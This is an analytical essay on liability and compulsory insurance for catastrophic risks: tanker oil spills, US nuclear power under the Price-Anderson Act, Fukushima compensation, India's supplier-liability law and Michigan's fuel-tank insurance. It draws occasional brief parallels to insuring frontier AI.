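### Why did spills fall?

Tanker spills have fallen enormously since the 1970s, even though ships carry more oil. These are ITOPF's worldwide figures for spills of at least seven tonnes:

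| Period | Spills per year | Of which over 700 tonnes | Oil lost over the period (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 78.8 | 24.5 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 45.4 | 9.4 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 35.8 | 7.7 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 18.1 | 3.2 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 6.3 | 1.8 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 42,000 |

Progress seems to have stalled in the last decade or so, and 2024 had six large spills, the most since 1997. The number of spills is a better measure of the trend than the tonnage, because one ship, the *Sanchi*, accounts for about 70% of the oil lost in the 2010s.

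The number of spills per year fell by 42% between the 1970s and the 1980s, before Congress passed the Act. The first tanker conventions took effect during the 1970s, so liability may have contributed to the fall, as may new rules on ship design and operation. World totals can't separate the effect of liability from the effect of those rules.

*OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (Homan and Steiner 2008) is the most direct attempt to measure the Act's effect. Homan and Steiner, both formerly of the Coast Guard, which enforces the Act, modeled the number of tanker and barge spills in US waters each year from 1976 to 2004. They adjusted for the amount of oil shipped, the price of oil, and the number and average size of tankers in the world fleet. Spills of more than 10,000 gallons were about 63% less frequent from 1991 onwards than the other factors would predict. For spills of more than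 1,000 gallons, their coefficient implies a fall of about 45%. Both estimates are separate from the effect of double hulls. Each additional percentage point of double-hulled tankers in the world fleet was associated with about 2% fewer of the larger spills, but this association disappeared when they used quarterly data.

The model compares the years before 1991 with the years after, so the 63% shouldn't be read as the effect of liability. The estimate includes everything else that changed at about that time, such as tougher inspections, emergency planning, and the oil companies' alarm after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. It can't isolate the effect of compulsory cover, because American law had required certificates for smaller amounts since the 1970s and certificates for larger amounts came in only at the end of 1994. It also can't isolate the effect of channeling, which the Act doesn't use in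 any strict form.

The study also has no comparison group. Worldwide, spills per year fell by 60% between the 1980s and the 2000s, close to the American estimate, although the two figures use different size thresholds and only the American one adjusts for traffic. I would not trust the study's claim that without the Act there would have been 26 large spills in 2004 instead of five, because it projects a pattern from 15 yearly observations 14 years ahead.

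Other evidence helps to identify what worked, but not what made owners do it:

- **Double hulls** make spills smaller. In Coast Guard records of accidents from 2001 to 2008, they reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges, according to statistical models of individual accidents.
- **Government inspection** helped in some forms. Among spills during oil transfers from 1991 to 1995, Coast Guard hull inspections reduced the amount spilled, while machinery inspections had no detectable effect.
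- **Vetting by oil companies** increased after the Act. The Petroleum Industry Research Foundation found large companies inspecting the ships they chartered more extensively and working more closely with independent owners. It saw signs of better ships in the American trade, but did not estimate how many spills this prevented.

None of this work gives a separate figure for the effect of traffic rules. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) attributed the drop in American spillage between 1991 and 1995 to several causes, including owners' greater awareness of what a spill would cost, action by port authorities, and stricter classification societies. This was a committee's judgment, not a measurement, but it is plausible. The causes are hard to separate because one can lead to another. For example, an oil company that fears liability under state law may inspect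 more ships as part of its vetting.

The staggered deadlines for the new certificates would have allowed a better test. Tankers needed them in December 1994 and tank barges in July 1995, while many dry cargo ships could keep their old ones until as late as December 1997. A researcher could compare the spill records of ships that already had the larger guarantee with those of ships that did not yet have it. Tankers and cargo ships differ in many ways, so the best comparison would be among the cargo ships, whose old certificates expired on different dates.

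## US nuclear power: shared cover under the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act requires every commercial nuclear plant in the US to have a single insurance policy that pays accident victims whichever company they sue. The Oil Pollution Act gives victims no such policy. If damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's policy, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the next $15bn or so.

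### Why the industry wanted a law first

In the mid-1950s the federal government was inviting private companies to build reactors. The companies wanted liability insurance of $50m or more, which no single insurer could sell. In 1956 insurers formed pools, in which each member takes a fixed share of every risk. McClure, in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, records that the two pools selling liability cover began with 243 members and could offer an unprecedented $60m per plant.

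That was still too little, because early studies suggested that an accident, though very unlikely, could cause $1bn of damage or more. Insurers couldn't offer that much, because they had few reactors to spread the risk over and almost no accidents to base prices on. They also feared paying twice for the same accident, because an insurer that had already pledged all it could afford to a pool might have insured the plant's builder or component makers separately.

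One faulty part could have made a reactor maker liable for damages worth more than the company. According to *Economic Management of Future Nuclear Accidents*, large suppliers would have refused to deliver without legal protection, because they would have faced either very expensive insurance or the risk of bankruptcy.

Under the 1957 Act, the government promised, for a small fee, to pay up to $500m on top of $60m of private insurance. Congress also capped total liability at the combined $560m. Without the cap, an owner who feared a $1bn accident might have refused to run a reactor even with $560m of protection.

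Congress did not at first make anyone strictly liable. Some lawyers wanted it to, but insurers worried that the idea would spread to other dangerous industries. Under a compromise reached in 1966, if the federal regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a large release that does substantial damage outside the plant, the defendants give up most of their defenses, including that they were careful. After a smaller accident, victims still must prove their case under ordinary state law.

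In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's guarantee for large reactors with retrospective premiums, at first up to $5m per reactor. The guarantee effectively ended in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its license and private money passed the original $560m, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021).

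### One policy for everyone who may be liable

Suppose a valve fails at a nuclear plant, radioactive material escapes, and a court orders the valve's manufacturer to pay the neighbors $50m. The manufacturer's ordinary liability insurance won't pay, because it excludes nuclear accidents at insured plants. The plant's policy pays instead, because it covers anyone who may be liable for the accident, even if the policy doesn't name them. Whichever company the victims sue, the money comes from the plant's policy. This arrangement is called economic channeling, whereas most other countries with nuclear power use legal channeling.

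The arrangement kept insurers from having to pay twice, so they could commit more money to each plant's policy. It also speeds up settlements, because defendants have little reason to argue about which of them should pay.

American insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary business policies, as they did with nuclear risk. The nuclear insurers had a replacement policy ready that covered everyone who might be liable for an accident, but nobody has written one for AI.

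The drawback is that the valve manufacturer has less to lose from careless work. The pools that insured the plants themselves also gave up the right to recover nuclear losses from suppliers. The one remaining gap McClure found in the suppliers' protection was that a plant's owner could still sue a careless supplier to recover its deductible or income lost while the reactor was shut. No insurer would cover the supplier against a claim for the lost income.

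### The present layers

Each plant site must carry $500m of private liability insurance. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes this as a single limit for the life of the policy, so a large claim leaves less for later claims unless the insurer agrees to restore the limit. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

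If damages from an accident exceed $500m, the operators of all large reactors in the country owe a retrospective premium of up to $158m per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, which brings the total cover to about $16.3bn. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims further, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

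Here is how the layers would divide two imaginary accidents, each involving one reactor:

| Who pays | $2.4bn accident | $100bn accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance on the site | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Retrospective premiums | $1.9bn ($20m per reactor) | $15.0bn ($158m per reactor) |
| 5% surcharge | – | $0.75bn ($7.9m per reactor) |
| Victims, unless Congress acts | – | $83.7bn |

Like the oil funds' levies, these premiums are the same for careful and careless companies, so they do little to make owners careful at their own plants. But they give owners a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because a company with 20 reactors could owe $3.2bn for an accident at a competitor's plant.

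The money could arrive slowly. Owners pay at most $24.7m per reactor a year, so collecting the full premium would take more than six years. Once payments passed 15% of the total, a federal court would also have to approve a plan for who gets paid first. An accident that used the whole sum might force other reactors to close for checks, which would reduce their owners' income just as the premiums came due. The total also shrinks as reactors retire. The US had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020.

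Reactors under 100 megawatts don't take part in the shared layer, and their liability cap is still the $560m that Congress set in 1957. One NuScale design puts up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Under the rules in force in early 2025, one policy of at most $74m would cover all six, and the government would pay for any further damage up to the cap. The newest designs, which have the shortest safety record, would therefore rely on a public guarantee that large reactors no longer have.

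### Three organizations that inspect the plants

**American Nuclear Insurers (ANI)** is the successor to the 1956 liability pools. Its members are insurance companies, and it writes all nuclear liability policies in the United States. Its engineers inspect each site and set an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to the premium. The premium also depends on how many people live nearby, and a neighboring data center can raise it.

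On *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW, ANI engineer Seth Breitmaier says the inspections are meant to make claims less likely and to make sure ANI can defend against those that come. Inspectors look at groundwater monitoring, waste shipments, fire protection, emergency response and the program that tracks workers' radiation doses. Much of this prevents harm, but good dose records also help ANI defeat lawsuits, even when keeping them makes nobody safer.

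ANI puts about 75% of each liability premium into a reserve fund and returns part of it after ten years. The refund depends mainly on the whole industry's losses, so one owner can do little to increase it. The rating factor targets individual plants, but the sums are small. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses nearly $1m in revenue for each day it is shut down, about as much as it pays in liability premiums for a year. ANI probably has more influence through its power to refuse cover, because a large reactor needs it to operate and no one else sells it.

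**Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL)**, the plant owners' mutual insurer, mainly insures the plants themselves, not harm to the public. The NRC requires at least $1.06bn of property insurance at each site so that the owner can afford to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL currently sells it. ANI's members reinsure some of that risk.

The nuclear industry founded the **Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)** in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect plants and share good practice. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. INPO sells no insurance, but Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL requires its members to join INPO. An owner that left INPO would therefore risk losing the property insurance that the NRC requires.

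### What victims received after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a loss of cooling partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and by then the insurers had money ready for them. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

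The lawsuits took much longer, with the last ending in 2003. The insurers settled a class action over residents' economic losses. In total they paid about $71m, of which $29m went on expenses rather than compensation. This was well within the $140m that the NRC says private insurers had available, so nobody had to pay a retrospective premium.

Nearly 2,000 people also sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation, but the courts dismissed their claims for lack of evidence that they had received a large enough dose. Those rulings may well have been right, since Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable health effects from the accident. The NRC decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the defendants kept all their defenses. No accident has yet triggered the 1966 compromise.

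Price-Anderson did very well at paying people with simple evacuation losses in full and on time, but it has never faced a large accident. From 1957 to 2018, insurers paid about $522m in losses and expenses over 243 alleged incidents, including Three Mile Island. That total is roughly the limit of a single site's policy today.

### Did inspections and insurance make reactors safer?

American reactors have run much better since the accident. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. No US commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979.

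Output measures reliability, not safety, though a plant that rarely breaks down gives its operators fewer emergencies to handle. It is also hard to credit any one institution for the rise in output, which stayed below 60% of capacity until 1988, when Price-Anderson was more than 30 years old and INPO more than eight.

The best-known argument for INPO comes from Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the owners' shared fear that another serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Rees found that INPO used this fear effectively, partly by showing chief executives each other's ratings in private meetings. In one example that Trout (2024) cites from the book, a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

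That case also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. The NRC had already shut down the plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The company was losing money every day because of the shutdown when INPO put pressure on it.

The main evidence on insurers is Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (2023), which relates liability and property premiums to key measures of nuclear safety. Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), concludes that insurance can improve safety at firms working with new technologies. According to Trout, Gudgel's data show that ANI's rating factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private.

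This suggests that ANI can tell safer plants from less safe ones, which many insurers cannot do with their clients. It is much weaker evidence that ANI made any plant safer. Breitmaier says that ANI follows the NRC's reviews and uses INPO's work when judging whether a new operator is ready. If ANI does the same with existing plants, some of the correlation may exist because the three organizations read each other's reports.

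The timing also counts against insurance as the main cause. Insurers had covered reactors for more than 20 years before the Three Mile Island accident, and the law had provided for retrospective premiums since 1975, but the industry created nothing like INPO until the accident prompted it to. The accident also led the NRC to order changes to equipment, control rooms and operator training.

Owners also had reason to change because an accident could damage their own plants. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost roughly $973m, almost 14 times what the liability insurers paid. Even an owner with no liability to the public would have wanted to avoid that expense. AI developers have less of this incentive because a model can empty strangers' bank accounts without damaging the developer's data centers.

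Every large American reactor has the same regulator, belongs to INPO and buys insurance from ANI and NEIL, so there are no plants without these influences to compare them with. The evidence for peer inspection seems better than the evidence for premiums, but it comes from an industry whose regulator could close a plant. Insurance may have helped most through NEIL's membership rule, which made it hard for an owner to avoid its peers' inspections.

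### One serious accident in 400 reactor-years?

In arguing for insuring frontier AI, Trout (2025) cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The official study from 1975, then the latest, had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events as showing that the insurers' estimate was closer.

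The insurers had some reason to be pessimistic. By the late 1960s, the property pools had paid about $1m for an overheated reactor core at Waltz Mills, Pennsylvania, and expected to pay nearly $2m for another at Lagoona Beach, Michigan.

The chance of a disaster inferred from a premium will usually be higher than the insurer's own best estimate. Today's premium of $1.1m for $500m of cover would be fair if each site suffered a total loss about once in 455 years. But insurers also have to pay for smaller claims, inspections and legal costs, and they want a margin in case they have underestimated the risk. ANI then returns some of the premium.

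Later experience fits the official figure better. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core-damage accident. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about 11. At the official rate of one per 20,000, the chance of even one was only about one in five. But the Three Mile Island accident itself was very unlikely at the official rate, because the country had only several hundred reactor-years of experience by 1979.

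Both facts make sense if reactors were fairly dangerous in the 1970s and became much safer afterwards. In that case, the insurers were right to distrust the official estimate in 1981. That doesn't mean they can price a rare disaster accurately, and they have been cautious about how much they cover. The $60m that the pools offered in 1957 would be worth nearly $700m today, so the current $500m limit is lower in real terms.

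### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap lets reactor owners avoid paying for the worst accidents, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market research institute AIER, argues for leaving both insurance and safety to the market.

Three reactors released radioactive material in the 2011 Fukushima disaster. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American cap for three reactors at one site would be $47.8bn, because each would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. It also cites media estimates of more than $90bn in damage to the public at Fukushima, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage above $200bn. The American scheme would therefore have covered about half of the lower figure and less than a quarter of the higher one.

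The yearly value of the subsidy is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage above the cap. Suppose an accident at one 1,000-megawatt reactor does $200bn of damage, which leaves about $184bn uncovered:

| Chance of this accident per reactor-year | Subsidy per reactor per year | Subsidy per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $9.2m | $1.17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.8m | $0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.18m | $0.02 |

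Published estimates vary about as widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22m per reactor per year under the cap Congress set in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3m. The Congressional Budget Office estimated only $600,000 in 2008. Horst, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, also aims to correct earlier work on the subsidy. All such estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance of an accident far worse than any the United States has had. At the lower end, the subsidy is too small to affect whether anyone builds a reactor.

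Supporters of the Act reply that it guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly, and that it has cost taxpayers very little. Claims from an accident have never exceeded the first layer of insurance. But a guarantee has value even if nobody has used it yet, as fire insurance does in a year without a fire.

Abolishing the liability cap would not enable reactor owners to pay for a $200bn accident. Under Price-Anderson, victims can draw on about $16bn, most of it from companies that had nothing to do with the accident and that victims could not otherwise successfully sue.

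That is a good argument for shared premiums, but shared premiums don't require a cap on what the responsible owner pays. Congress could keep the premiums and make that owner pay the rest of the damage from its own assets. Or it could keep the cap and charge each reactor a yearly fee for the risk the public carries. The 1957 Act charged for the government's guarantee, though McClure considered the fee so small that the guarantee was "in effect a subsidy".

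## Nuclear operators as the only defendants: Fukushima and India

Most countries with nuclear power, though not the United States, use legal channeling, which makes the operator the only possible defendant. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, victims knew whom to claim from, but the operator could pay them only with the Japanese state's help. In 2010, India adopted a weaker version of the rule that let the operator recover its losses from suppliers, but it abandoned that version in 2025.

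### What the treaties do for suppliers

Legal channeling spread through the mostly European Paris Convention and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries anywhere. *Vienna, Paris and Brussels Conventions*, an archived government note, says the operator is strictly liable under both. The main exceptions are warlike acts and, in some circumstances, grave natural disasters. A later treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, also admits countries that belong to neither earlier treaty but apply the same principles in their own laws. WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) gives India, Canada and the United States as examples.

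The Paris Convention's drafters wanted to give victims one defendant, avoid duplicate insurance and protect the nuclear industry's suppliers. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists protecting suppliers among the convention's primary objectives. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry body, cites easier exports as a reason to exempt suppliers.

The Convention's limits on recourse normally bind the operator's insurer as well as the operator. These limits leave very little recourse beyond any that a supply contract grants. If a contractor's engineer sabotages a plant, the operator can recover the compensation it paid from the engineer, who will not be able to repay billions, but not from the engineer's employer. The Convention leaves damage to the plant itself to ordinary law, so a supplier whose valve wrecks a reactor may still owe the reactor's owner a great deal, unless their contract rules it out.

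### Who paid for Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled its generators and cooling pumps. Reactor cores melted, and explosions released radioactive material. Japan belonged to none of the treaties then, but its law followed their principles, with the large exception that it did not cap the operator's liability. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) calls unlimited liability rare.

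The Government of Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) made TEPCO, the utility that ran the Fukushima plant, strictly liable and exempted everyone else from liability. The Act excuses an operator after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", but the government took the view that the magnitude 9.0 earthquake did not qualify. If it had, victims would have lost their claim against TEPCO and had to rely on the government's duty to take "necessary measures" to relieve them.

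The Act required ¥120bn of cover for the site, about $1.5bn at the time. TEPCO (2026) expected its total compensation payments to pass ¥11.74tn by the end of September 2026, so the compulsory cover came to about 1% of that total. Private insurers didn't pay the ¥120bn, because their policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. The state paid it under an indemnity agreement, which the Act requires for losses that private policies exclude. TEPCO received ¥188.9bn this way, including some from the cover for a second plant nearby.

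Injured people received less than the full ¥11.74tn. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) lists ¥7.4tn of the payments made by April 2025 under companies and sole proprietors, a category that includes decontamination costs.

TEPCO had net assets of only about ¥1.6tn at the end of March 2011. In an ordinary bankruptcy, most of the compensation would have gone unpaid. Japan's parliament therefore created a state-backed facility, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to keep the company solvent.

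When TEPCO is about to run out of money for compensation, it asks the facility for more. According to the *Debt Management Report 2026* from Japan's Ministry of Finance, the facility holds interest-free government bonds that it can exchange for cash on demand. It passes the cash to TEPCO as a grant. TEPCO has now made 172 such requests. The facility recovers the money slowly through yearly contributions from TEPCO and other electricity companies. This resembles the American retrospective premium, except that Japan designed it after the accident.

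The Japan Times (2023) reported that the government expected to need ¥15.4tn of these bonds. Japan's Board of Audit found that the government had not yet recovered about ¥8tn, according to RNA News. TEPCO currently plans to pay ¥200bn a year towards compensation, so it would need 40 years to repay ¥8tn alone. Other utilities' contributions should shorten that, and the state also hopes to recover decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares. But the state borrows to redeem the bonds and charges TEPCO no interest on them, so taxpayers bear a cost even if the full amount is repaid.

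In return, the facility took control of TEPCO, and it will keep more than half of the voting rights under TEPCO's *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). Existing shareholders lost much of their investment but kept their shares, which they probably would have lost in a bankruptcy.

For victims, the regime worked fairly well. TEPCO had paid about ¥1.3tn by late October 2012, and over two million victims eventually filed claims directly with the company. Claimants could also use a free public mediation service, which had resolved 23,363 cases by February 2019, 18,890 of them by settlement (Torruella (2020), in *Imamura v. General Electric Company*). But some victims have waited a very long time. In September 2026, more than 15 years after the accident, an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90m to 103 of the 221 people in one lawsuit, or about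 ¥870,000 each (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026).

Fukushima is much less encouraging about prevention. An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament found that TEPCO had overlooked new scientific evidence about tsunamis and prepared poorly for a severe accident. Unlimited liability had not made the company careful enough. TEPCO could never have lost more than its own assets, and the 1961 Act already provided for the government to give whatever aid was necessary above the compulsory cover, subject to parliament's approval.

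### The suits against the reactor makers

The American company General Electric (GE) designed all six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and built three of them. Toshiba and Hitachi built the others. Victims sued the makers in Japan and the United States, but courts in both countries dismissed the suits without deciding whether the design was negligent.

In Tokyo, about 3,800 claimants from Japan and 32 other countries sought largely symbolic sums from the three reactor makers. They alleged that the makers had failed to make necessary safety updates and argued that their exemption from liability violated Japan's constitution. The court rejected the claims in July 2016 (The Sun's *Fukushima reactor makers not liable*).

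A group of Japanese residents and businesses then sued GE in Massachusetts, on behalf of perhaps 150,000 people. They alleged that GE had lowered the natural cliff at the site by more than 60 feet to save money, and had put the emergency generators and seawater pumps in basements without flood protection. In April 2020, an appeals court upheld the dismissal. Torruella, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that Japan was an adequate place to bring the claims because the plaintiffs could recover from TEPCO, even though Japanese law gave them nothing from GE. By then, TEPCO had paid out more than ¥8.7tn.

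American service members who said they were exposed to radiation during the Fukushima relief effort sued TEPCO and GE in California. They lost on appeal in 2020. The court applied Japanese law, under which only the operator is liable, according to Justia's *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power Co* (2020).

French victims of the *Amoco Cadiz* oil spill had collected many times more in Chicago than the cap would have allowed them at home. The Massachusetts plaintiffs already had an uncapped claim in Japan against a company that was paying, so they had a weaker case for suing a second defendant. An American court might be less willing to respect foreign channeling if the party it made liable had run out of money.

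### India lets the operator sue its suppliers

Indian lawmakers wrote their nuclear liability law with the Bhopal disaster in mind. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in the city killed thousands of people, and the company settled five years later for $470m, which many Indians considered far too little. In June 2010, while Parliament was considering the bill, a court sentenced former managers of the plant to just two years in prison. The verdict caused an outcry, and legislators demanded that reactor makers share responsibility for accidents.

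The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 still directed victims to the operator and capped the operator's liability at ₹15bn, then about $325m. But section 17(b) let the operator recover what it had paid from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service had caused the accident, even if no contract provided for this. Another section preserved people's rights under other laws, and suppliers feared that victims could use it to sue them directly.

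GE and Westinghouse, the main American reactor makers, did not sign contracts to build reactors under the law. Indian companies objected too, and their reluctance held up orders for domestically designed plants. A firm that sold a ₹10m component could in principle owe ₹15bn, 1,500 times its price. Rules issued in 2011 limited recourse under a supply contract to the contract's value or the operator's liability, whichever was smaller. Suppliers doubted that this limit would apply to claims under section 17(b), which did not depend on a contract.

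Russia's state nuclear company went ahead with more reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, though Indian officials said the liability law had raised the price.

In 2015 the state-owned reinsurer GIC Re and other Indian insurers set up a ₹15bn pool. It offered one policy to the operator and separate policies covering suppliers against recourse. The government also published its view that victims could not sue suppliers. Insurers were selling two sets of policies for the same accident, the duplication that the Paris Convention's drafters had wanted to avoid. The pool made the suppliers' risk insurable, but it did not bring in the American companies.

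In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 Act with a new nuclear law, the SHANTI Act. The operator can now recover from a supplier only if a written contract allows it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage, much as under the Paris Convention. The new law also lets private companies operate plants, and caps operators' liability at ₹1bn to ₹30bn, depending on reactor size. The highest cap was worth about $330m when the law passed, almost exactly as much as the old ₹15bn cap in 2010. The state covers further damage up to a total of 300m SDR, or about $400m, whereas compensation for Fukushima has cost well over 100 times that amount.

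### Was liability the real obstacle?

Supplier liability gets much of the blame for India's stalled projects, but each of them had other problems:

- **Jaitapur**, a French project for six very large reactors, faced local protests and years of argument over the price of its electricity. Reactors of the same design ran far over budget in France and Finland, and Areva, the original supplier, had to hand its reactor business to the utility EDF.
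- **Mithi Virdi** in Gujarat, the first site for Westinghouse's reactors, met resistance from farmers over land. The project moved to Kovvada, on the other side of the country, and in 2017 Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy.
- **GE's** proposed reactor was a new design that no country had yet built, and India wanted one with an operating record.

The Russian contracts also show that a foreign supplier could accept the law on the right terms, although a state-owned company may tolerate risks that a private one would refuse. The liability rule probably delayed some projects, since suppliers had consistently complained about it and Indian firms without land or tariff disputes objected as well. We can't say how many more reactors India would have built without it. The 2025 law won't let us isolate the rule's effect either, because it changed supplier liability and opened the industry to private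 companies at the same time.

There is also no evidence that section 17(b) made any supplier more careful. India had no major nuclear accident while the section was in force, and most of the companies it was mainly meant to influence stayed out of the Indian market.

### What happens to the designer's incentives

The legal scholars Michael Faure and Tom Vanden Borre criticized legal channeling on economic grounds in *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (2008). A reactor's designer and the companies that make its parts can affect the chance of an accident. If the law exempts them from liability, they have less reason to spend on safety. Faure and Vanden Borre preferred the American approach, in which suppliers remain legally liable.

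The standard reply is that the operator can pay for a safer design. Suppose a reactor maker could halve the yearly chance of an $80bn accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, by making a change that costs $20m. Over 40 years the change would prevent about $160m of expected damage. The designer loses nothing in the accident, so it will make the change only if its customer pays. How much the customer will pay depends on what it stands to lose:

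| Most the operator could lose to victims' claims | Most it would pay for the safer design |
|---|---|
| $80bn | $160m |
| $20bn | $40m |
| $400m | $0.8m |

The first two operators would buy the change, but the third would not unless it was also worried about losing its plant. Immunity for suppliers therefore does the most damage when the operator's liability is also capped at a low amount, as it now is in India.

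The reply also works only if the buyer can tell a safer design from a riskier one. A large utility with its own engineers has some chance of telling them apart, but a shop that licenses an AI model has almost none.

Defenders of channeling add that regulators check reactor designs before anyone builds them, and that a bad accident would ruin a designer's reputation. They can also point out that TEPCO had about 40 years to move the Fukushima generators to higher ground. That is a good reason to hold the operator liable, but a weaker reason to exempt the designer, which may know about a flaw that its customers have not noticed.

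The American approach may not do much better on this point, because the plant's insurance and the industry's shared premiums pay on the supplier's behalf. The law would have to leave a designer with some of the loss to give it a real financial reason to take care. One way would be to let the operator recover a fixed share of its payments from a supplier at fault, up to the value of the supply contract, a ceiling similar to the one in India's 2011 rules. Suppliers would need some insurance, but a maker of small parts would no longer risk ruin over a single sale.

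## Compulsory cover measured: fuel tanks, oil wells and cars

Tanker spills and reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate confidently how far insurance helped prevent them. Leaking fuel tanks, abandoned oil wells and car crashes are common enough for economists to estimate the effect of insurance rules, and the results are mixed. Leaks from fuel tanks in Michigan fell when private insurance replaced a public fund. A bond requirement in Texas drove financially weak oil producers out of business. Compulsory car insurance, however, seems to have increased traffic deaths.

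### Fuel tanks: similar cover at a different price

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules requiring the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to show they could pay for leaks. The minimum cover was $1m per leak. Bare steel tanks rust, the fuel can reach drinking water, and many stations are small businesses that could not pay for a bad leak themselves.

Tank owners could either buy private insurance or join a state fund, if their state had one. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds and financed them mainly through fuel taxes. Owners in such funds typically paid $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fiberglass or old bare steel. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private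 insurance.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 1997, three insurers charged between $825 and $1,350 a year for a station with three new fiberglass tanks. For a station with three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, two of the insurers charged $3,800 and $5,610, and the third refused cover.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch:

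| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate from this that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400m in clean-up costs.

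That estimate is probably too high. Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate had more room to fall. If the rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, Michigan's would have reached 3.5 without the switch. On that assumption, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks and saved about $250m, which is still a large effect.

Premiums gave owners a reason to replace old tanks early. A station with three 25-year-old tanks saved about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, and paying for the replacement earlier cost it roughly $2,700. Among stations that stayed open throughout the period, the number of tanks more than 20 years old rose by 31% in Illinois but did not rise in Michigan.

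These long-lived stations account for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. Most of the rest came from stations that closed. The stations Michigan lost had been more likely to leak, although it didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

The study's main weakness is that only one state made the switch. Michigan also had older tanks than its neighbors, and a federal rule required every tank to resist corrosion by December 1998, so some Michigan owners may just have made required changes a few years early. Private insurance may also have discouraged owners from reporting leaks, since one large insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. But the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and regulators required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank, so Yin and colleagues doubt that hidden leaks explain the difference.

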